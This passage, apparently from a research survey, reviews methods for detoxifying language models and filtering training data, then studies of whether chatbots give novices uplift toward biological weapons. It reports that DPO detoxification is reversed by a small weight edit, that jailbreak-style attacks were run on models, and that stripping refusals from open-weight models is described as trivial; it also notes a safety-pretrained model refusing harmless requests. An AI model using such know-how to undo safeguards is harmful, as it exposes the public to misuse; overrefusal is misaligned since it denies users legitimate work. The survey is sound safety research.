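Here x is a text and a is a property such as being non-toxic. The original model supplies p(x), and a small classifier that reads the model's activations supplies p(a | x). At each step, PPLM shifts those activations slightly to raise p(a | x) before the model generates the next word.

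| GPT-2 with | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The word filter achieved little, since a model can be abusive without using any listed word. PPLM's lead over further training is doubtful. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so the team sampled only ten continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, a 0.17 probability of at least one toxic continuation in ten would rise to 0.37 in 25.

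*GeDi* (2020) describes a method for steering a large language model with a smaller one that can write either toxic or non-toxic text on request. For every possible next word, the method compares the probabilities the small model assigns to that word in each mode. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the text is non-toxic, and shifts the large model's choice toward words that make this probability higher.

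### DExperts, one word at a time

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the "expert", on about 1.4 million comments that no human annotator had marked as toxic, and another, the "anti-expert", on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. DExperts changes the original model's score z to

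z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z⁺ is the expert's score, z⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength. Liu and colleagues used α = 2.

Suppose the prompt is "The man in the waiting room called her a", and only three words can follow. The scores below are invented.

| | taxi | friend | cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score z | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Expert z⁺ | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Anti-expert z⁻ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
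| 2(z⁺ − z⁻) | +1.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| New score | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability before | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Probability after | 72% | 27% | 1% |

To get the probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A word filter would probably let "cow" through, but here its probability falls almost to zero because the two extra models score it in the context of the rest of the sentence. Both models learned from the same kind of online comment, so subtracting one's scores from the other's cancels out whatever they share, such as a commenter's style.

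Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM) using a larger version of GPT-2. They measured fluency by the output's perplexity under another language model (lower is better).

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
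| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 |

PPLM, the best method in the 2020 comparison, had almost no effect here. DExperts did best, and it matched GeDi with about 650 comments as training data. It needs only a model's output scores, so it also worked on a small version of GPT-3 whose weights Liu and colleagues could not see. *UniDetox* (2025), which introduces a rival method, tested later models (OPT, Falcon and LLaMA 2) and found that DExperts' performance varied more across them than its own method's did.

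Crowdworkers also judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2, but by a smaller margin than the automatic scores might suggest. When shown one continuation from each model, they rated DExperts less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they rated GPT-2 less toxic. This is consistent with the automatic scores, because most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless whichever model wrote them, so the raters often saw little difference.

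### Where human raters disagreed with the scorer

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind ran a larger human study in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), using a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. They tested PPLM, filtering the training data, and an output filter that drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as clean. The output filter alone cut toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.05, and adding strict filtering of the training data cut it to 0.01.

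At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per method. On average, they also found the detoxified models less toxic, and they ranked the methods in roughly the same order as Perspective did. But for continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters disagreed with it more as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest treatments, most of these continuations were false positives.

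As a model produces fewer toxic outputs, a larger share of the outputs flagged by an unchanged scorer are harmless. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 500 of 10,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 450 of them and 190 harmless ones, a precision of 70%. If detoxification reduces the toxic outputs to 50, it flags 45 of them and 199 harmless ones, and precision falls to 18%. Any further improvement in the score then comes mostly from removing harmless text.

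The scorer's mistakes also had a pattern. Of the continuations scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Other mistakes may have come from the benchmark's 20-token limit, which can cut a longer word down to "ass". Welbl and colleagues found that people and the scorer agreed more often on longer passages.

Human ratings also have weaknesses. Welbl and colleagues found only moderate agreement among their raters (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and noted that people from different backgrounds can reasonably disagree about what is offensive. Rating abusive text is also unpleasant, which limits how much of it a team can decently ask people to do.

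### What detoxification did to minority groups' language

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods (further training, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter) on harmless text that a detoxified model should handle well. The text consisted of tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those with identity terms.

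Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, this ratio rose to almost 400. Only GeDi at high strength produced a ratio that extreme, but the gap widened with every method whose strength they varied.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found that every method produced less toxic text than GPT-2, but all except further training also produced less fluent text. Fluency, style and relevance all declined more on prompts in African American English. Relevance declined most, because the models tended to change the subject. Some of the general decline arose because the methods were trained on website comments but tested on tweets, but that alone would not explain the difference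 between dialects.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often mentions the minorities it targets, so both the dialect and mentions of minorities become correlated with toxicity. Xu and colleagues did not test DExperts, but its formula shows how large the effect can be. If the anti-expert scores a harmless dialect word one point higher than the expert does, with α = 2 the word's odds fall by a factor of e², about 7, each time it might appear.

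Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss of coverage. Their models trained on filtered text got worse at predicting text about women, text about several ethnic minorities and text in African American English. The scorer also exaggerated the difference in toxicity between dialects. It gave their most strictly filtered model a toxicity probability of 0.22 on prompts in African American English and 0.14 on White-aligned prompts, but human raters found the continuations about equally harmless. The raters judged only 100 continuations per dialect, too few to rule out a small difference.

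A small change in perplexity does not prove that detoxification has preserved a group's language. Welbl and colleagues showed that an output filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε raises the average prediction error per token by at most −(ln ε)/n on a text of n tokens. A filter that blocked 99% of 100-token texts about actresses would therefore add at most 0.046 to an average error of about 3.4.

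### A scorer that changed and is about to close

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling its users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used it to rescore the benchmark's prompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The prompts were unchanged, but the number scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% fall, but these counts give 46%.)

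Many papers had compared new scores for their own methods with older methods' published scores. Since later versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, this favoured the newest method. UDDIA, a method from late 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same text scored 23.6% a few months later. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly changed rank, so large differences probably still hold, but a lead of a few points between papers from different years is little evidence of a better method.

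*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and raises several further objections to it. *RealToxicityPrompts* had treated a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say the scores cannot be read this way because Jigsaw normalised them on a set that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text. The service also scores a text without information about who is speaking to whom.

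Their most serious objection is that developers used Perspective both to select training data and to score the resulting models. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used it to score models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to a Jigsaw manager in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). If Perspective wrongly treats mentions of gay people as toxic, a model that stops mentioning them gets a better score. Welbl and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a different classifier for their output filter.

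Perspective is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. The announcement cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a fixed reference. Researchers will be able to use these to compare a new scorer with Perspective, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for a new model's output. The replacements have familiar faults. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's own data, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that users call.

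### What preference training left in the network

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of a medium-sized GPT-2 that they had detoxified with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a form of fine-tuning that trains a model on pairs of continuations, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely while keeping the model close to its original state. The researchers generated the toxic continuation in each pair by using PPLM to steer text towards toxicity instead of away from it.

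Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of units. When the preceding text triggers a unit, the unit adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running calculation, which makes some next words more likely. Lee and colleagues found units that promote swear words and insults. Subtracting the contribution of one such unit reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that these units help produce such language.

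DPO reduced the score further, to 0.208, but left these units almost unchanged. It made tiny changes throughout the network that together caused the text to trigger the toxic units less often. Lee and colleagues describe the model's ability to produce toxic text as bypassed rather than removed. To check this, they made a small edit to the detoxified model's weights, and its toxicity returned to 0.458 without making it worse at predicting ordinary text.

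*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) repeated the analysis on several models and called the earlier explanation incomplete, because lower activation of the toxic units accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the drop must come from elsewhere in the network, but this does not undermine the finding that the toxic units survive training. Perspective and human raters could not have detected these units because they judge only the text a model produces.

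## Training experiments with and without toxic or sexual data

Researchers can find out what toxic text does to a model by training two versions, one with the text and one without it. An audit cannot establish this. For example, Dodge and colleagues could not tell whether C4 or later fine-tuning had biased the model they tested. If the two versions have the same design, training settings and later fine-tuning, only their pretraining data can explain a systematic difference between them.

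Chance and corpus size complicate comparisons between models trained with and without toxic data. Training starts from random weights, so even two models trained on identical data score slightly differently, and few teams can afford enough repeat runs to measure this variation. Deleting toxic documents also shrinks the corpus, so a filtered model may do worse just because it was trained on less text.

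### Filtering with hateful phrases

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at Cohere ran an early experiment of this kind in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They wanted to catch hateful pages that contain no word on a blocklist. Rathi and Radford cite the paper among work showing that filtering reduces toxicity.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text and wrote short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American." They then placed each statement after the opening of every document and used the model to calculate log p(t | d), the log-probability of statement t given document d. If this value is high, the document probably expresses similar views. The filter dropped every document for which any statement scored above −4.0. Together with a word list, it removed 3.7%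 of the corpus.

Eleven colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 9.43% of the documents marked for removal harmful, compared with 0.66% of the others. Harmful documents were therefore about fourteen times as common in the marked group, but the filter's precision was under 10%. If the marked group was the top 10% of documents by score, as the paper implies, recall was about 61%. Another 5.86% of the marked documents described or opposed hateful views. The filter also removed a newspaper's rules asking commenters to be civil.

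The team then trained models with 355 million parameters and measured their maximum toxicity with Perspective. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Word list only | 0.88 | 62.2% |
| Word list, then further training on phrase-filtered text | 0.80 | 61.9% |
| Word list and phrase filter from the start | 0.78 | 67.5% |

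The fall from 0.93 to 0.78 is fairly convincing, but the smaller differences are not. Adding the phrase filter to the word list seems to restore five points of accuracy, although removing more text should not undo the damage done by the word list. Filtering on one phrase also gave lower toxicity (0.75) than filtering on all the phrases, which should remove at least as many documents. Chance may explain both results.

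Ngo and colleagues' own follow-up does not support their suggestion that filtered models score worse on standard tests partly because the tests contain offensive text. After they removed test passages containing listed words, a smaller model trained on filtered text scored 46.2% on LAMBADA, compared with 48.9% for a matching model trained on unfiltered text.

Welbl and colleagues reached the same idea that year through work on fine-tuning. A model trained further on clean text has to forget what it has already learned, so they asked whether filtering the data throughout training would work better. Their filters removed documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, cutoffs much stricter than the usual 0.5.

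### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues objected that deletion wastes scarce text and can make a model less robust and more biased. They preferred to keep the bad text and label it for the model.

Their method, conditional training, splits each document into sentences and scores each one with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. A program puts a marker meaning "good" before every sentence on the acceptable side of a threshold and one meaning "bad" before the rest. On the patients' forum page from the first section, the sentence with the slur would get the bad marker and the grapefruit warning the good one. Ordinary pretraining maximises log p(x) for a document x. Conditional training maximises

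log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …)

where xⁱ is the i-th sentence and cⁱ its marker. The model learns from every sentence, but it also learns which kind of sentence follows which marker. To get clean text, the user starts the model off with the good marker.

The team tested this on 124-million-parameter models trained on 3.3 billion tokens from The Pile. The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. They also tried filtering, repeating the remaining documents to keep the number of training tokens the same. Filtering was among the best methods for reducing toxicity, but it lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, while conditional training raised it slightly.

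To test whether timing mattered, Korbak and colleagues trained models normally for 50% or 90% of the tokens and introduced the toxicity scores only for the remainder. All of these models remained more toxic than one trained with the markers throughout, even though 10% of the training tokens is far more than developers normally use for fine-tuning. Ngo and colleagues had found almost no such gap in toxicity (0.80 against 0.78), but they compared different methods and measured the worst outputs instead of the average.

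Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the results, so the models may have learned its mistakes too. When another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke offensive replies, the replies kept getting more toxic over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. Conditional training also teaches a model to write bad text for anyone who can set the marker. Google nevertheless used such markers on a fraction of the training data for PaLM 2, a language model released in 2023, and Korbak and colleagues describe the results for toxicity as good.

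### Twenty-eight models compared

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and The Pile. The versions differed in age, mix of sources, or how strictly Perspective or a quality classifier had filtered them. One set used C4's original word list, which its makers had not tested in this way.

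The researchers measured how often each model wrote toxic text, how well it recognised toxic text, and how well it answered questions on other subjects. They fine-tuned every model on the same examples before the recognition and question-answering tests. The figures below are percentage changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
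|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The word list reduced toxic output by about a quarter, but Perspective achieved almost the same reduction while removing a third less data.

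The loss of recognition is less certain than the fall in toxic output. Longpre and colleagues could do only one run per version, and their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one of the four recognition tests. Drops of 1% or 2% could therefore be noise, although the drops grow steadily as the filter gets stricter. Most of the 5.2% drop comes from two sets of examples designed to fool classifiers. On the harder of these, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while on ToxiGen, a large set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%.

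Question answering may have weakened because the models had less text to train on, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were also 2.5 times as long as the average. However, removing the least toxic 8% of the data improved question answering, so a smaller corpus does not always make a worse model.

Quality filtering raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, which fits the audits showing that such filters keep a good deal of harmful text. But removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output by about 10%. These opposite filters may have had similar effects because both were compared with the same unfiltered model, which happened to produce unusually little toxic text.

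Longpre and colleagues advised developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and to curb toxic output afterwards, since methods for doing so already existed.

### Image generators

Filtering can also change who appears in a model's output. In 2022, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator, DALL·E 2, and found that this left too few women in the model's output. C4's word list had a similar side effect.

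OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. If a filter removes 20% of 1,000 pictures of women and 5% of 1,000 pictures of men, 800 and 950 remain. Counting each remaining picture of a woman 1.25 times and each picture of a man about 1.05 times gives the two groups equal influence again. Reweighting doesn't restore the lost variety, because the model still trains on only 800 different pictures of women.

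The makers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator also released in 2022, began with a strict filter for sexual images and later loosened it. Comparing successive releases gives weaker evidence than comparing matched models, because a developer may change other things between releases. Still, the change is consistent with research on filtered image generators, which Longpre and colleagues summarise as showing that filtering makes the models less harmful but can reduce their performance or introduce new biases.

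### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed the advice to deal with toxicity later and deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained a series of one-billion-parameter models, each version twice, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the mix. They kept the clean text the same for every model, so none did worse because it had less of it.

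They expected the added text to help because a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal space, and some directions must overlap. The paper measures the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. Twelve concepts in four dimensions, for example, must have an average entanglement of at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. In a tiny model of that size, trained on artificial sequences, a concept with few examples was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples reduced the difference. If toxicity is rare in clean text, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing a model away from toxicity would then disturb them too.

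The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations were only about one percentage point more accurate at detecting toxicity in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none.

The effect on output was larger. Li and colleagues used steering and DPO. Steering shifts some of the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it writes. DPO is the preference training that Lee and colleagues had examined in GPT-2. The table gives Perspective scores from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the error in predicting ordinary text (lower is better).

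| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
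| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Comparing the models at the same steering strength makes the 4chan model look better than it should, because strong steering raised its prediction error to 3.23. The rows above therefore pair treatments with similar errors. In these pairs, steering worked much better with 4chan text on the ToxiGen prompts but about equally well with or without it on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO results support the paper's claim better, since adding 4chan text more than halved the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts with almost no increase in prediction error. With ordinary instruction fine-tuning, adding 4chan text lowered the score only slightly, from 28.0 to 25.8.

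With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data and rose again beyond that. The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Rewriting harmful pages

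*Safety Pretraining* starts from the opposite concern, that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, had a language model rate the safety of 10,000 web texts, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. They combined two kinds of classifier and used the less safe of the two scores for each text, which favours recall over precision.

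They then had another language model rewrite harmful pages to keep the information but present it in a safer setting. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching and racism to a child. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens. The team also turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles.

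Some harmful text stayed in the training data, marked with a tag much like Korbak and colleagues' "bad" marker. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure favours continuations that make this tag unlikely.

The resulting model has 1.7 billion parameters. The combined measures reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% without lowering scores on standard tests, though the model also refused some harmless requests. Filtering was only one of the measures, so this result does not isolate its effect. Judging by O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the improvement is unlikely to last if other people retrain the model.

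### Whether a model must know toxic text to reject it

Li and colleagues add raw abusive text to the training data and *Safety Pretraining* removes or rewrites it, yet both report safer models, partly because they measured different things. Perspective scores rudeness, whereas an attack succeeds when a model helps with something harmful, such as fraud or malware, which it can do politely. The methods are also similar in that both models still learn about harmful content. The *Safety Pretraining* model learns what harmful requests and racist violence are from text that labels or explains them.

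The remaining disagreement is about who will control the finished model. Without detoxification, the model Li and colleagues trained with 10% toxic data was considerably more toxic than the clean one (46.1 against 31.2). A company that runs the model on its own computers can apply steering to every answer, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out. DPO changes the weights, but Lee and colleagues reversed its effect on toxicity with a small edit. Adding toxic text therefore makes more sense for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

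These experiments also test Gao and colleagues' view that a good model should understand racist text and choose to ignore it. A model evidently does not need to train on much toxic text to avoid writing it. The strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues' study halved toxic output, and Korbak and colleagues found that filtering worked nearly as well as labelling. Recognising toxicity seems to require some exposure, but fine-tuning on labelled examples can make up most of the deficit, except perhaps on examples designed to deceive the model.

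Li and colleagues' DPO result is the best evidence that exposure to toxic text helps a model to reject toxicity. However, it comes from small models and one extreme source of abuse. It also does not show that the text has to be unlabelled, since Korbak and colleagues got very clean output by training on labelled sentences. The benefit does not seem to extend to precise, specialist knowledge, because Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions well.

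## Weapons-risk studies and the entry of governments, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, first researchers and then governments worried that even a polite model could help someone make a weapon. To prevent this, a filter would have to remove hazardous knowledge as well as toxic text. Developers lose little by removing a page of insults, but removing a page about how a virus spreads may discard the work of someone trying to stop it.

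The harm also became harder to measure. Researchers can count insults in a model's output, but they can't run an experiment to see whether the output causes an attack. Instead, they tested parts of the process that could lead to one.

### A drug-discovery program and a classroom exercise

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) described an early and widely discussed test. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had a program that proposed molecules for new medicines and used toxicity data to avoid dangerous ones. The team made it favour toxic molecules instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program proposed 40,000 substances in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules.

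Nobody made or tested any of these substances. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, notes that the exercise showed how easily a team can redirect such a program, but not that the new molecules are poisonous. The team members were professional drug designers, so the exercise shows little about what a novice could do. The case is awkward for data filtering because designing safe medicines requires the same data that led the program to poisons.

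Sandbrink argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that language models could teach people about dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. A model can combine many sources, explain them to a non-expert and mention things the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink left open whether the models of 2023 taught such subjects better than a search engine.

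Soice and colleagues at MIT reported a classroom exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might obtain a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The answers worried the team, who recommended removing harmful concepts from training data, having models independently tested, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Deep Ignorance* tested this kind of data filtering on language models about two years later.

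The paper describes the exercise as qualitative and "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The exercise had no comparison group without chatbots, and the students could also use search engines. So it shows that chatbots would discuss the subject with novices, but not that they added anything beyond what an hour of searching would provide. Soice and colleagues also thought it unlikely that any of the accessible pathogens discussed would cause a pandemic, even if someone released one deliberately.

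### Two trials of planning and research

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI both published trials with a comparison group in January 2024. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams of three play attackers and write an attack plan. The main comparison used 12 of the teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

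Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. The geometric mean of these scores is √5.625, or 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have given 2.88. The geometric mean gives a lower score to a plan that is weak in one respect, which makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

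Teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The experts did not consider any team's plan satisfactory. Because there were only 12 scores, the 95% confidence interval implied by the published scores is wide, from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but not against a moderate one.

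A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model. An extra team, skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, received the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to the team's careful reading of the academic literature. The score may be too high, because only four experts assessed the plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

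One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. Because RAND tested the models with their refusals in place, its result shows little about what they had learned from their training data, so it is weak evidence for or against filtering that data.

OpenAI partly avoided this problem. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, which outside specialists marked without knowing who had used the model.

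GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists may have gained more because they knew what to ask or because their version answered everything, but the trial can't separate these explanations.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected to a statistical correction in OpenAI's analysis, and that the gains would have counted as significant without it. Researchers make such corrections because running several tests at once raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one. But the correction makes a real effect easier to miss, which is arguably the worse mistake in a safety test. OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect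 only very large effects.

Walsh also thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions, since RAND tested only planning and OpenAI only the search for information. He thought it was hard to decide who should pay for such trials, because a company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, but outsiders usually cannot use special versions like the one OpenAI gave its biologists.

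### A trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well novices did practical laboratory work with help from language models. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the separate classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in the tasks.

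The five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had assumed certain completion rates when planning the trial, and biology experts and experienced forecasters made predictions in a companion study.

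| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The observed rates correspond to five people and four people. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result clearly contradicts the predictions that the models would more than double the completion rate, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

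Other results suggest that language models did help. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the group with models. A statistical analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

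Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This makes sense for skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, which are easier to learn by watching. The models were also unreliable in some of the written work, often giving incorrect DNA sequences for the cloning task. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. However, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, so users with more practice might have gained more.

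Of these studies, Hong and colleagues' trial comes closest to real conditions, but the participants received a laboratory and supplies and worked on separate, simplified tasks, so the trial can't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and their users are improving. By October 2026, the models they tested were more than a year old.

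None of these trials compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so even if a model had clearly helped its users, the results would not have shown how much of that help filtering could prevent.

### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

In 2026 a RAND team tested several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in an interview that the models were about as able as leading closed ones and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable people could do it. Such models are also easy to find. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 results under a common term for models with their refusals removed.

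The safeguards that Guerra described train a model to refuse certain questions. The knowledge stays in the weights, much as the toxic units remained in GPT-2 after preference training. This is a large part of why filtering is appealing for open-weight models. But Guerra did not compare filtered models with others, and she doubted that anyone would ever build a fully tamper-resistant safeguard. Her team recommended further defences outside the model, including controls on genetic material and early detection of misuse.

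### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that a lack of information is seldom what stops an attacker. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 (about 0.017%, misprinted in their report as 0.0001%) used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths was zero. They also found that the troubling answers their models gave mostly repeated information already on the internet. Guerra likewise calls getting information out of a model one small step, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. On this view, filtering out biology makes a model less useful to doctors and scientists and adds very little safety.

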